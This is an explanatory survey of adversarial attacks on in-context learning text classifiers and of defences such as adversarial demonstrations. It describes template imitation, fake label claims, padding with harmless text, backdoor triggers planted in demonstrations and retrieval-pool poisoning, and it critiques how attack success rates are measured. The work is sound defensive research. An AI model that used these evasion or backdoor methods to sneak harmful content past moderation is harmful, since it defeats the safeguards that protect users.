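# Defending in-context learning classifiers against adversarial text: targeted and general methods, and how they are tested

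## How an in-context learning classifier works and where adversarial text enters

In-context learning (ICL) adapts a language model to a task by putting instructions and a few solved examples in its prompt, without changing the model's weights. The same model can sort product reviews into positive and negative in one call and forum posts into toxic and harmless in the next, because everything specific to the task is in the prompt. This suits jobs where labelled data are scarce or the target keeps changing, such as content moderation. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) built an ICL classifier for advertisements of illegal goods and services. They report that, with 22 times fewer labelled examples, it did about as well as fine-tuned models, which are trained further on labelled data.

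People who post such advertisements want the classifier to label the ads harmless. They write the text it classifies, and some can also alter the examples. In both cases, they exploit the fact that in ICL the model receives the instructions, the examples and the text to be classified as one string. It separates these parts by statistical pattern, not by a strict grammar like that of a programming language.

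### From prompt to label

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, a study of attacks on ICL classifiers and of defences against them, write the prompt as

$$P = [t;\ D;\ x_{\text{test}}]$$

where $t$ is the instruction, $D$ the set of demonstrations (the labelled examples) and $x_{\text{test}}$ the test text, the one that needs a label. The semicolons mean that the parts follow one another end to end. The model $M$ gives each label $y$ in the permitted set $Y$ a probability, and the classifier returns the most probable one:

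$$y_{\text{test}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} M(y \mid P).$$

This notation leaves out the template, the fixed wording and separators that mark off the parts. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, include it as a function $\pi$ that wraps every text and its label:

$$P = I \oplus \pi(x_1, y_1) \oplus \dots \oplus \pi(x_k, y_k) \oplus \pi(x_{\text{test}}, *)$$

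Here $I$ is the instruction, $\oplus$ joins strings, and the asterisk stands for an empty label. The test text has the same wrapper as the demonstrations but no label, so the most likely continuation is a label.

A small prompt for kettle reviews shows the parts:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | Decide whether each review is positive or negative. Reply with one word. |
| Demonstration | Review: "Boils fast and looks lovely." Label: positive |
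| Demonstration | Review: "The handle broke within a week." Label: negative |
| Test text | Review: "Quiet, sturdy and easy to clean." Label: |

The template consists of the words "Review:" and "Label:" and the line breaks. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60, "negative" 0.15, and all other continuations a total of 0.25. He et al. keep only the label names and rescale their probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20, so the classifier answers "positive" with a confidence of 0.80. If no label name is among the model's 50 most likely outputs, they count the answer as wrong.

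*When Context Sticks* (2026) cites earlier work in which replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones often reduced accuracy only slightly. This suggests that the demonstrations mostly show which labels exist and what an answer looks like. The order of the demonstrations can matter more than which ones are chosen. Label names also matter, however. Wu and colleagues found that the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged rose from 8% to 42% when the labels had no explicit meaning.

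For two-way decisions, He and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that adding demonstrations improves accuracy until it levels off at around 16 to 32 demonstrations. With thirteen categories, accuracy was still rising at 128. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the template's influence decays exponentially as demonstrations are added. This does not imply protection against attack, because the theorem concerns the wording around genuine demonstrations and does not cover a test text that contains fake ones.

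### Three points of entry

Yu and colleagues sort attacks by whether the adversary alters the test text, the demonstrations, or the pool of stored examples from which a retriever (a search component) picks demonstrations similar to the test text. Anyone who can post a message controls a test text. Altering the demonstrations or the pool requires some access to the prompt or to the source of its examples.

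Adversarial text can enter through the test text, and the oldest family of attacks changes its words and characters. Synonyms, typos or invisible characters shift the model's probabilities while keeping the meaning intact for a human reader. These methods normally query the target model repeatedly and keep the edits that make the correct label less likely. They work well on ICL classifiers when the attacker has that access. Yu and colleagues ran three of them against LLaMA-2-7B with eight demonstrations on six datasets, and on average the attacks removed between 54% and 68% of the classifier's original accuracy.

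*ICL-Evader* adds three families that go after the prompt as a whole:

- Fake Claim puts an assertion about the label into the text itself. It works to the extent that the model fails to separate material for judgment from statements about how to judge it.
- The Template attack imitates the template inside the test text. Separators are ordinary characters that anybody can type, so the boundary between demonstrations and test text blurs and the model ends up labelling the wrong passage.
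- Needle-in-a-Haystack dilutes harmful text in a mass of harmless text. A moderation rule asks whether a message contains anything harmful, whereas the model's probabilities respond to how much of the message looks harmless.

Adversarial text can enter through the demonstrations, the examples included in the prompt. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) altered only these examples and left the test text unchanged. Their method, advICL, uses the model's output scores to choose small word and character changes that keep each example close in meaning to the original. On DBpedia, a topic classification dataset, the attack success rate (ASR, roughly how often an attack changes the answer as the attacker wants) against LLaMA-7B was 59% with one demonstration, 91% with four and 98% with eight. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that ICL becomes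 less robust as demonstrations are added.

Two features of the test complicate that conclusion: the attacker may alter every demonstration, so it can change more text when the list is longer, and the attack success rate (ASR) counts only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, the ASR rose from 42% with one demonstration to 56% with eight because accuracy without an attack rose from 69% to 92%, while accuracy under attack stayed at 40%. On DBpedia, accuracy under attack did fall with more demonstrations, from 29% to 2%.

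Attack success rates vary a good deal between tests. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Wang and colleagues reached 100% against LLaMA-7B with eight demonstrations. Yu and colleagues ran advICL on the same dataset against LLaMA-2-7B, also with eight demonstrations, and got 14%. A variant of the attack works without knowing the test text. Wang and colleagues tuned one set of altered demonstrations on a handful of texts, and it succeeded 72% of the time on unseen DBpedia texts.

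An adversary can tamper with the labels instead. An attack by Yu and colleagues that swaps the labels of demonstrations averaged an ASR of 89% against ordinary ICL. Random labels have been found to do little harm, but an attacker can choose a damaging assignment that chance would seldom produce.

Backdoor attacks use the demonstrations to plant a trigger, which is a word, phrase or style that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) added a trigger to some demonstrations that already had the chosen label. Every label stayed correct, so a person checking for mislabelled examples would find none. The model learns to associate the trigger with the label and applies that association to any test text containing the trigger. In a second version, the trigger is an unusual prompt format, so the user's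 text needs no change. Across three datasets, the attack averaged 95% success on the OPT family of models. The second version succeeded every time with OPT-13B on SST-2, while accuracy on clean text fell only from 92.0% to 90.2%, so routine accuracy checks would hardly reveal it. The attacker needs a lot of access, because the threat model assumes they can construct the demonstrations.

An attacker needs less access to poison the retrieval pool. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) assume an adversary who can edit part of the pool but doesn't know the model, the template or the test texts. Their ICLPoison method makes small changes to stored examples but keeps their labels, choosing the changes that most distort the internal representations of a freely available stand-in model. Even GPT-4 lost about 10% of its accuracy. Crude contamination does far less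 damage. When Yu and colleagues replaced half of the examples with irrelevant ones, the average attack success rate was only 4% for ordinary in-context learning.

In the same experiments, retrieving demonstrations with the best retriever lowered the success rate of word and character attacks on the test text by about 5 percentage points, presumably because closely related examples guide the model better. Yu and colleagues also report that retrieval raised the success rate of attacks on the demonstrations by about 2 points, which they attribute to overreliance on retrieved examples. This second effect is weak, since with BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, the average success rate over their three demonstration attacks is no higher than without retrieval.

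### The ICL-Evader test bed

He and colleagues tested their three attacks and their defences on one set-up, with three binary tasks:

- sentiment analysis, on 4,360 texts from SST-2, where the attacker wants a negative text to pass as positive;
- toxicity detection, on 5,000 online comments, half of them toxic;
- detection of illicit promotion, on 5,600 texts from search engines and social networks, again split evenly.

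The main classifier uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 32 randomly selected demonstrations. On clean text, it correctly labels 94.6% of the sentiment texts, 90.4% of the toxicity texts and 90.9% of the illicit promotion texts. The attacks were also run on DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger system, through its maker's online service. It is unclear how many demonstrations DeepSeek had, because the paper reports that it did best with none but labels the table of its accuracies as 32-shot.

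The attacker has no access to the target's weights and cannot query it while preparing the text. Most earlier attacks need many queries, which a moderation system could notice and respond to by blocking the sender. The table shows the success rates without any defence, measured as the percentage-point drop in the share of negative, toxic or illicit texts that the classifier catches.

| Attack | Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
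| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake Claim | Sentiment | 95.3 | 19.6 |
| Fake Claim | Toxicity | 69.2 | 8.0 |
| Fake Claim | Illicit promotion | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Template | Sentiment | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| Template | Toxicity | 88.4 | 82.2 |
| Template | Illicit promotion | 95.7 | 74.8 |
| Needle-in-a-Haystack | Sentiment | 95.3 | 97.9 |
| Needle-in-a-Haystack | Toxicity | 83.2 | 40.8 |
| Needle-in-a-Haystack | Illicit promotion | 47.9 | 14.5 |

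An attack can lower the detection rate by no more than its starting value. The Llama classifier caught 88.4% of toxic comments before the attack, so a fall of 88.4 points means it caught none afterwards. The Template attack reduced Llama's detection rate to zero on all three tasks, despite the 32 genuine demonstrations, and reduced DeepSeek's to zero or close to zero.

The other two attacks carry over less evenly. Fake Claim drops from 69.2 to 8.0 on toxicity and from 95.3 to 19.6 on sentiment, so the larger model seems much less affected by it on two of the three tasks. This is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' description of the attack as generally consistent across the two models. Needle-in-a-Haystack is also much weaker on toxicity and illicit promotion. It almost always succeeds on sentiment, but some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible, because a text with one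 negative sentence among many positive ones is arguably mostly positive.

Even for the no-query condition, He and colleagues found the best settings for each attack by a grid search against the Llama classifier itself. For the Template attack, they also discarded harmless filler texts that the classifier had wrongly flagged. A real attacker without queries could do neither, so the Llama column shows results for an attacker who happened to guess well. How much the guess matters depends on the task. On toxicity, all eight tabulated combinations of label names and separators for the Template attack worked perfectly. On illicit promotion, the share of previously detected texts that got through ranged from 18% to 100%. The DeepSeek column is a better guide to a blind attack because those tests reused settings chosen on Llama.

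He and colleagues report different undefended Fake Claim rates on Llama in their attack and defence tests, which affects every later comparison. Between the two sets of tests, the rate falls from 69.2 to 62.2 for toxicity and rises from 78.9 to 95.5 for illicit promotion. The paper does not explain the change. They chose some settings in the attack tests to save resources rather than to maximise attack strength, which could explain the rise but is unlikely to explain the fall.

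They also tried four older methods that edit words or characters: TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and BadCharacter. Because querying the Llama classifier was not allowed, they ran these methods against the much smaller multilingual BERT model, fine-tuned for each task, and then passed the edited texts to the Llama classifier. Detection fell by at most 8 points on toxicity, 10 on illicit promotion and 12 on sentiment. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for a model trained with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, also reports that classic edits to the form of a text have little effect on that model.

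This is good evidence that word-level edits made on BERT transfer poorly, but not that ICL classifiers resist word-level edits in general. Yu and colleagues measured losses of over half when the attack could query the target. Transfer probably also depends on the model used to create the attack. Yu and colleagues found that most attacks carried from one large language model to others of similar size kept a success rate of 15% to 40% on RTE.

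### Targeted and general defences

A targeted defence relies on knowledge of one attack or family of attacks, while a general defence is meant to work without advance knowledge of the attack. Most defences fall somewhere between the two, so it is useful to compare them by how much knowledge of the attack is built into each.

The defences in *ICL-Evader* show why the labels "general" and "targeted" can mislead on their own. The paper presents adding attacked examples with correct labels to the demonstrations as a defence against all three attacks, and randomly generated separators as a specific defence against the Template attack. Yet the first defence requires more knowledge of the attacks. The defender needs samples of every attack in advance, and the combined defence reserves a share of the demonstrations for each one, typically 10%. Random separators require no samples and assume only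 that an adversary will imitate a conventional template.

Warnings in the prompt range from general to targeted. The shortest one that He and colleagues tried only asks the model to evaluate the content carefully. A longer one is far more targeted because it mentions fake claims, extra question-and-answer pairs and hidden harmful statements, which amounts to a list of their own three attacks. A practical way to place any defence on this scale is to ask what the defender would have to rewrite if the attacker switched methods.

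Both targeted and general defences can act on the incoming text, the prompt, the model's weights or the model's answers. A filter that deletes one known trigger word and a program that paraphrases every message both act on the text, but only the filter depends on a particular attack. A defender can also put the same attacked examples into either the prompt or the training data. Training on them takes more resources and changes the model's weights, but the examples contain no more information about other attacks.

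Evidence from trained models supports this. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests how models that score texts, such as the rerankers that reorder search results, perform under one kind of threat after training against another. Robustness often transferred poorly between word-level edits and injected content. Training on injected content most clearly improved resistance to injection, but it typically helped less against word-level attacks, and for rerankers the correlation with robustness could even be negative.

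## How attack success and the cost of a defence are measured

Studies of ICL classifiers calculate the ASR in different ways. The same answers from the same classifier can give an ASR of 52% under one formula and 72% under another. The choice of formula also affects how effective a defence appears, because researchers usually score a defence by how far it lowers the ASR.

### Definitions of attack success

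The formulas in use differ in which texts they count and in whether they subtract a baseline.

- The flip rate looks only at texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and gives the share that it labels wrongly afterwards. Wang and colleagues used it for their attack on demonstrations, and *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, defines ASR the same way.
- The recall drop is what He and colleagues call ASR: the fall, in percentage points, in recall, which is the share of the class of interest, such as toxic comments, that the classifier catches.
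- The relative drop divides that fall by the clean value. He and colleagues report it separately as rASR, while Yu and colleagues apply the same calculation to accuracy and call the result simply ASR.
- The error rate under attack covers every attacked text, including those the classifier would have got wrong anyway. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses it for attacks that aim at any wrong answer.
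- The target-label rate is common in backdoor studies. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, a defence against poisoned demonstrations, take test texts whose correct label is not the attacker's chosen one, add the trigger, and report how many receive the chosen label.

Suppose a classifier receives 100 toxic comments and catches 80. After an attacker edits the comments, it still catches 24 of those 80. It also catches 4 of the 20 it had missed, because an edit sometimes helps the classifier by accident, for a total of 28.

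| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | (80 − 24) / 80 | 70% |
| Recall drop | 80% − 28% | 52 points |
| Relative drop | (80 − 28) / 80 | 65% |
| Error rate under attack | (100 − 28) / 100 | 72% |
| Target-label rate | 72 answers of "harmless" / 100 | 72% |

The error rate and the target-label rate are equal here because there are only two labels and the model always gives one of them. An answer with no valid label would count towards the error rate but not the target-label rate.

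The flip rate ignores clean texts that the classifier already gets wrong, and a weak classifier gets many wrong, so He and colleagues reject it. The recall drop they use instead can understate attacks on weak classifiers, which have less recall to lose. This is why the Template attack on illicit promotion has a lower ASR against DeepSeek than against Llama, although its rASR is 100% against both.

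The target-label rate has no baseline, so ordinary mistakes count as successes. In the example, 20 comments would count even if the trigger did nothing. This matters most when the ASR is low. Ren and colleagues report that, for GPT-3.5 on SST-2, the ASR fell from 6.9% to 3.7% with their defence, while the error rate on clean text fell from 4.7% to 2.2%. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the two labels, about 2.5 points of the 3.2-point drop in ASR could come from better classification in general rather than resistance to the trigger.

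For text generation, Ren and colleagues do report the rate without a trigger, and it can be high. GPT-NEO-1.3B gave the attacker's chosen refusal in 71.5% of responses without the trigger and 90.5% with it. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests classifiers that learn from table rows placed in their context. For attacks on the test row, it uses random changes of the same size as a baseline and reports the difference between their flip rate and that of optimised changes.

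Reporting the underlying figures alongside the ASR avoids much of this problem. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) reports clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, the ASR and the average number of queries an attack needed. Readers can calculate the absolute and relative drops from the two accuracies, but not the flip rate, which depends on which texts' predictions changed.

### What a comparison of rates assumes

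Two studies that use the same formula may still measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that ASRs are comparable if both the quantities they are meant to measure are comparable and each rate measures its quantity accurately. The paper's examples involve attacks that get chatbots to break rules, but the argument also applies to classifiers.

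The number of attempts is one way to break the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that gave its own method 392 sampled responses per request and the rival method one. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

The main classifier used by He and colleagues is deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by sending it the same text again. An attacker could still post several versions of a message, and at least one of them will succeed more often than a single version would.

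The second condition concerns whoever or whatever decides that an attack succeeded. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, their expected ASRs are 60% and 46%.

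Attack success on a text classifier is normally judged by comparing the classifier's output with the original label. This works only if the attack leaves the correct label unchanged, which is doubtful for Needle-in-a-Haystack on sentiment. Suppose the attack fools the classifier on half of a set of negative texts. If a fifth of the others have become positive on any fair reading, and the classifier labels them positive, the measured ASR is 60% instead of 50%.

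*COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language models connected to outside tools, found a gap of similar size. The average ASR was 76.7% when fixed rules checked the record of each run and 83.3% when a language model judged whether the attacker had reached the goal.

### When a reduction exceeds the original rate

The attack success rate reduction (ASRR) is the ASR without a defence minus the ASR with it. It should be in percentage points, but papers often print a percent sign, which could also mean a relative reduction. Ren and colleagues report that their defence cut the ASR on SST-2 by 46.21% on four open models and by 46.15% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. According to their tables, the first figure is in points, because the average ASR on the open models fell from 74.3% to 28.1%. The second is a relative reduction, because the average on the two closed models fell from 7.0% to 3.8%, or only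 3.2 points.

A recall drop also depends on a clean baseline, which a defence can change. The classifier that catches 80 clean comments and 28 attacked ones has an ASR of 52 points. If a defence lowers the clean figure to 40 and leaves the attacked figure at 28, the ASR measured against the defended classifier's own clean recall falls to 12 points. The ASRR is then 40, although the defended classifier catches no more attacked comments than before. A relative drop has the same problem, since it falls from 65% to 30%.

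*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), on attacks that alter a model's stored weights, takes each defended model's own correct answers as the baseline, in order to compare defences with different clean accuracies. That isolates the effect of the attack, but it needs clean accuracy printed next to it for the reason just given. Keeping the undefended recall as the baseline avoids the false gain. The clean recall then cancels out:

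$$\text{ASRR} = (R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{adv}}) - (R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{adv}}^{\text{def}}) = R_{\text{adv}}^{\text{def}} - R_{\text{adv}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the undefended classifier's recall on clean text, $R_{\text{adv}}$ is its recall on attacked text, and $R_{\text{adv}}^{\text{def}}$ is the defended classifier's recall on attacked text. In this version, the ASRR is just the gain in recall on attacked text from the defence.

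He and colleagues do not state which baseline they use once a defence is in place, but their toxicity figures suggest it is the undefended one. Clean recall without a defence is 88.4%, and the Needle attack's ASR of 83.2 reduces it to 5.2%. Several combinations of defences have a reported ASRR of 94.8 against this attack, so the ASR with the defence must be 83.2 − 94.8 = −11.6. Measured from the undefended baseline, recall on attacked text is then 88.4 + 11.6 = 100%.

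The paper does not state this recall, so it is an inference from the tables. The other two tasks support the inference. On sentiment, a clean recall of 95.3%, an ASR of 95.3 and an ASRR of 100 again give 100%. On illicit promotion, the figures are 95.7%, 47.9 and 52.3, which give 100.1%, and rounding could explain the extra 0.1 points.

So an ASRR of 52.3 on illicit promotion and 94.8 on toxicity both mean that the classifier caught every attacked text. A reader who mistook these figures for percentages of attacks stopped would conclude that the defence worked about half as well on illicit promotion as on toxicity.

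### The classifier that calls everything toxic

A program that labels every message "toxic" has perfect recall on toxic comments under any attack. On He and colleagues' toxicity data, it would get the same Needle ASRR of 94.8 and an ASRR of 100 against the Template attack, which reduces the undefended classifier's recall to zero. Every attacked text in their tests is toxic, so only the program's performance on harmless text would show that it labels everything toxic.

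He and colleagues' companion measure is accuracy degradation (AD), the accuracy lost on clean text when a defence is added. Half of the toxicity texts are harmless, so the always-toxic program scores 50% against the classifier's 90.4%, an AD of 40.4 points. AD catches this extreme case, but it is a blunt measure of milder ones. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless texts passed:

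$$\frac{88.4 + 92.4}{2} = 90.4.$$

The undefended classifier wrongly flags 7.6% of harmless comments. If a defence made it catch every clean toxic comment but wrongly flag 29.2% of harmless ones, accuracy would be 85.4%, an AD of exactly 5 points. That AD would understate the harm to harmless comments, because the gain on toxic text would offset much of the loss on harmless text.

On a site where 100 of 10,000 comments are toxic, this loss would raise the number of false alarms from about 750 to about 2,900. He et al. give false positive rates for their undefended classifiers, but their defence tables give only accuracy. Neither measure covers harmless text that resembles an attack, which needs a separate test.

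AD at least requires a comparison with the undefended classifier. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises research on robust image classifiers for commonly reporting a defended model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack, but not an ordinary model's accuracy. A clean accuracy of 70% may be a large loss or no loss, depending on what the ordinary model scores. *VanillaBench* provides this comparison for 186 defended models.

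As well as reducing accuracy, a defence can increase model size and the delay per query. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* reports both, giving the added delay at the median and for the slowest tenth of queries. Delay also matters for ICL, since any defence that lengthens the prompt gives the model more to process on each query.

### One score for robustness and cost

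He and colleagues combine their two measures into a Defence Effectiveness score:

$$\text{DE} = \text{ASRR} - \lambda \cdot \text{AD}, \qquad \text{subject to } \text{AD} \le 5 \text{ points}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the number of points deducted from ASRR for each point of accuracy lost (AD), and it is set to 1. A defence with an ASRR of 60 and an AD of 3 therefore scores 57. One with an ASRR of 80 and an AD of 6 would score 74, but it is excluded because its AD exceeds the cap.

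The score relies mainly on the cap to penalise lost accuracy, because the rest of the formula gives accuracy far too little weight. Without the cap, the always-toxic program would score 94.8 − 40.4 = 54.4 against the Needle attack. Adding attacked examples to the demonstrations, a real defence that lowers the Needle ASR from 83.2 to 26.2 and accuracy by 2.4 points, scores almost the same, at 54.6.

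The cap on lost clean accuracy can also change how published results are judged. On AG's News, a news classification dataset, Ren and colleagues' defence lowered the attack success rate by an average of 49 points across four open models. It also lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 to 17.2 points, so it would be ineligible on all four.

DE is defined for a single ASRR, but He and colleagues test three attacks and do not say how to combine the results. Their tables list ASRR and AD separately and give no DE values, so readers cannot infer the rule from them. Suppose one defence achieves reductions of 90, 90 and 0, and another achieves 55 against each attack. The first has the higher average, 60 to 55, but the second has the higher minimum, 55 to 0. The minimum is the better guide if attackers can find out which attack still works, while the average suits a site where the mix of attacks is known and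 stable.

Nor is there an obvious reason for $\lambda = 1$. A point of ASRR is one more catch per hundred attacked texts, and a point of AD is one more mistake per hundred ordinary texts. How these trade off depends on how common attacks are and what each mistake costs. If a share $a$ of messages are attacks, a missed attack costs $c_m$ and a mistake on any other message costs $c_e$, the break-even weight is

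$$\lambda = \frac{(1-a)\,c_e}{a\,c_m}.$$

If attacks make up 1% of traffic and a missed attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, $\lambda$ is 99. In 10,000 messages, the defence that scored 57 would then catch 60 more attacks and make 297 more mistakes on the rest, assuming accuracy falls as much on real traffic as it did in the test. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would be right for this site only if a missed attack did 99 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

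*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) plots usefulness against security for many settings of a detector, rather than fixing how much usefulness a gain in security is worth. It marks the Pareto-optimal settings, where no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A site with many users and few attacks can then choose a different setting from a site under constant attack. With several attacks, each needs its own curve, or the designer still has to decide how to combine them.

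## Showing the model attacked examples with their correct labels

Adversarial training is a common way to defend an ordinary text classifier. The defender attacks some of the training texts, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them together with the clean texts. An ICL classifier learns its task from demonstrations in the prompt, so the defender can put the attacked texts there instead. For example, the defender might include a toxic comment that claims to be harmless, with the label "toxic", in the hope that the model will label similar comments the same way.

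### What is lost when the weights do not change

Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, tried this on Codex, a language model trained on computer code, which they used to turn English questions into database queries. Leaving out the description of the database that their prompts also contain, they write ordinary ICL and its adversarial version as

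$$y' = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x, \mathcal{M};\ \theta)$$

$$y' = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x, \mathcal{M} \cup \mathcal{M}_{\text{adv}};\ \theta)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\mathcal{M}$ the clean demonstrations, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{adv}}$ the attacked ones and $\theta$ the model's weights. The weights are the same in both lines. In adversarial training, each attacked example shifts $\theta$ a little towards the correct answer, and the shift remains after training ends. In ICL, an attacked example has an effect only while it is in the prompt.

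Zhuo and colleagues give two reasons to expect attacked examples to help less in a prompt than in training: a prompt has room for few examples, and nothing optimises the model to pick up the features of a text that survive an attack. The model also has to process the attacked examples again with every query, and if the number of demonstrations is fixed, each attacked example takes the place of a clean one. However, the defender can swap the examples within minutes and needs no access to the model's weights.

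On Codex, attacked examples had only a limited effect on robustness, but adding more demonstrations helped. The attacks were typos, synonyms, deleted, swapped or inserted words, paraphrases, and distracting questions added at the end. Most of these have no common pattern that a few examples could show, which may be why the attacked examples had so little effect. Codex was also writing database queries, which is harder than choosing between two labels, so the result suggests but does not establish that attacked examples would do little for classifiers.

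### Refusal examples as a precursor

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes In-Context Defense, which uses demonstrations to protect a chat model. The defender collects a few harmful requests with the model's refusals and puts these exchanges before every user's message. One or two exchanges are enough, and they add at most 2% to the computation. With this defence, the success rate against Llama-2 fell from 21% to 0% for an attack that appends an optimised string to the request.

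Wei and colleagues explain this with a simple model of the chatbot. They treat its responses as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight $\lambda$, and a safe one, with weight $1-\lambda$. Each refusal in the prompt makes it more likely that the rest of the conversation is of the safe kind. If a typical refusal is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable under the safe distribution as under the harmful one, then

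$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

refusals bring the expected harmfulness of the response to within $\epsilon$ of a purely safe model's. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 2$, the bound is 2.7, so three refusals suffice. The number grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, which fits the finding that very few examples do the job.

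The theorem assumes that the requests in the demonstrations and the request under test come from the same distribution. It also assumes that earlier conversation leaves the two distributions unchanged and affects only the balance between them. The demonstrations therefore only make the model more likely to do something it already learned in safety training.

A chat model can refuse a doubtful request without doing much harm, but a classifier has no equivalent fallback. If it labels every doubtful comment "toxic", it will flag harmless ones. Its demonstrations therefore have to help it distinguish disguised harmful text from harmless text.

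### Building the prompt in AdvDemo

He and colleagues call their version the Adversarial Demonstration defence, or AdvDemo. It has five steps:

1. Apply an attack to texts from the training data, keep their true labels, and store the results in a pool.
2. Choose the total number of demonstrations $N$ and the share $r$ that will be attacked. The prompt then contains $N_{\text{adv}} = \lfloor rN \rfloor$ attacked demonstrations, rounded down, and $N - N_{\text{adv}}$ clean ones.
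3. Draw that many at random from the pool and from the clean examples.
4. Arrange them with the attacked ones at the beginning, at the end, or scattered at random.
5. Put the instruction in front and the test text behind, as in any ICL prompt.

With 32 demonstrations, a share of 10% gives three attacked examples and a share of 15% gives four; the rest are clean. For Fake Claim, He and colleagues tried shares of up to 50%, or 16 attacked examples.

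The attacked demonstrations come from the training set and the attacks under test from the test set, so they share no text, but they probably share the style of the attack. To measure the loss in accuracy, He and colleagues built the demonstrations with the strongest setting of each attack, and they tested every defence against the same setting. If they used these demonstrations throughout, the prompt contained the same attack wording that the classifier was tested on.

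Needle-in-a-Haystack makes AdvDemo take more compute than the number of demonstrations suggests. In the strongest setting, each harmful text is surrounded by 16 harmless ones. Three of these demonstrations contain 51 texts, so with the 29 clean demonstrations, the prompt contains 80 texts instead of 32. If the texts are similar in length, the model processes two and a half times as many demonstration words on every query.

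### Results on three tasks

The table gives the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B with and without AdvDemo. The last column gives the share of attacked texts that the defended classifier catches, calculated from the ASR. This calculation again assumes that He and colleagues measure the drop from the undefended classifier's recall.

| Task | Attack | ASR without | ASR with AdvDemo | Attacked texts caught with AdvDemo |
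| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Fake Claim | 62.2 | 4.6 | 83.8% |
| Toxicity | Template | 88.4 | 88.4 | 0% |
| Toxicity | Needle | 83.2 | 26.2 | 62.2% |
| Illicit promotion | Fake Claim | 95.5 | 51.7 | 44.0% |
| Illicit promotion | Template | 95.7 | 95.7 | 0% |
| Illicit promotion | Needle | 47.9 | 0.56 | 95.1% |
| Sentiment | Fake Claim | 95.3 | 5.84 | 89.5% |
| Sentiment | Template | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0% |
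| Sentiment | Needle | 95.3 | −2.57 | 97.9% |

Excluding the Template attack, AdvDemo brings the ASR below 6 in four of six cases, a large effect for three or four examples and no training. The two weaker results involve different attacks. On toxicity, the examples stop nearly all Fake Claim attacks, but a good part of the Needle attacks still succeed. On illicit promotion, they stop nearly all Needle attacks, but more than half of the advertisements with a fake claim still get through. He and colleagues do not explain this difference. Chance may play a part, because the defence draws its few attacked examples at random and the paper gives one figure per case, with no spread over repeated draws.

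Accuracy on clean text fell by 2.4 points for toxicity, 1.2 for illicit promotion and 2.1 for sentiment. According to the paper's text, the loss stays below 1.5% in all cases with a 10% share of attacked examples and random placement. A note to the table gives the share as "10/15%", so the larger losses may come from prompts with 15%. The accuracy loss is small for all three placements, but the paper plots the reduction in attack success only for random placement. It is therefore unclear whether placement affects that reduction, though it could, given how sensitive ICL is to the order of examples.

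Needle's ASR on sentiment is negative because the defended classifier identifies 97.9% of negative reviews buried among positive ones, while the undefended classifier identifies only 95.3% of negative reviews on their own. If AdvDemo only helped the model ignore the padding, the two figures should be about equal. The higher figure suggests that the model has begun to treat the padding itself as a sign of a negative text. A general shift towards answering "negative" would have the same effect. The defended classifier's recall on clean text would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not report it.

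There is good reason to suspect that the model relies on such a shortcut. Attackers disguise only texts of one class, so every attacked demonstration carries that class's label. From three comments that assert their own harmlessness, all labelled "toxic", the easiest rule to learn is that such an assertion means "toxic". He and colleagues note that assertive statements are also common in ordinary messages, so a filter that removed them aggressively would cause too many false alarms. A classifier that had learned the rule from its prompt would have the same problem. Ordinary test texts would seldom reveal it, since few of them contain the attack's typical features. A defender could add harmless texts with those features and the label "harmless", though this would require more demonstrations, and He and colleagues do not report trying it.

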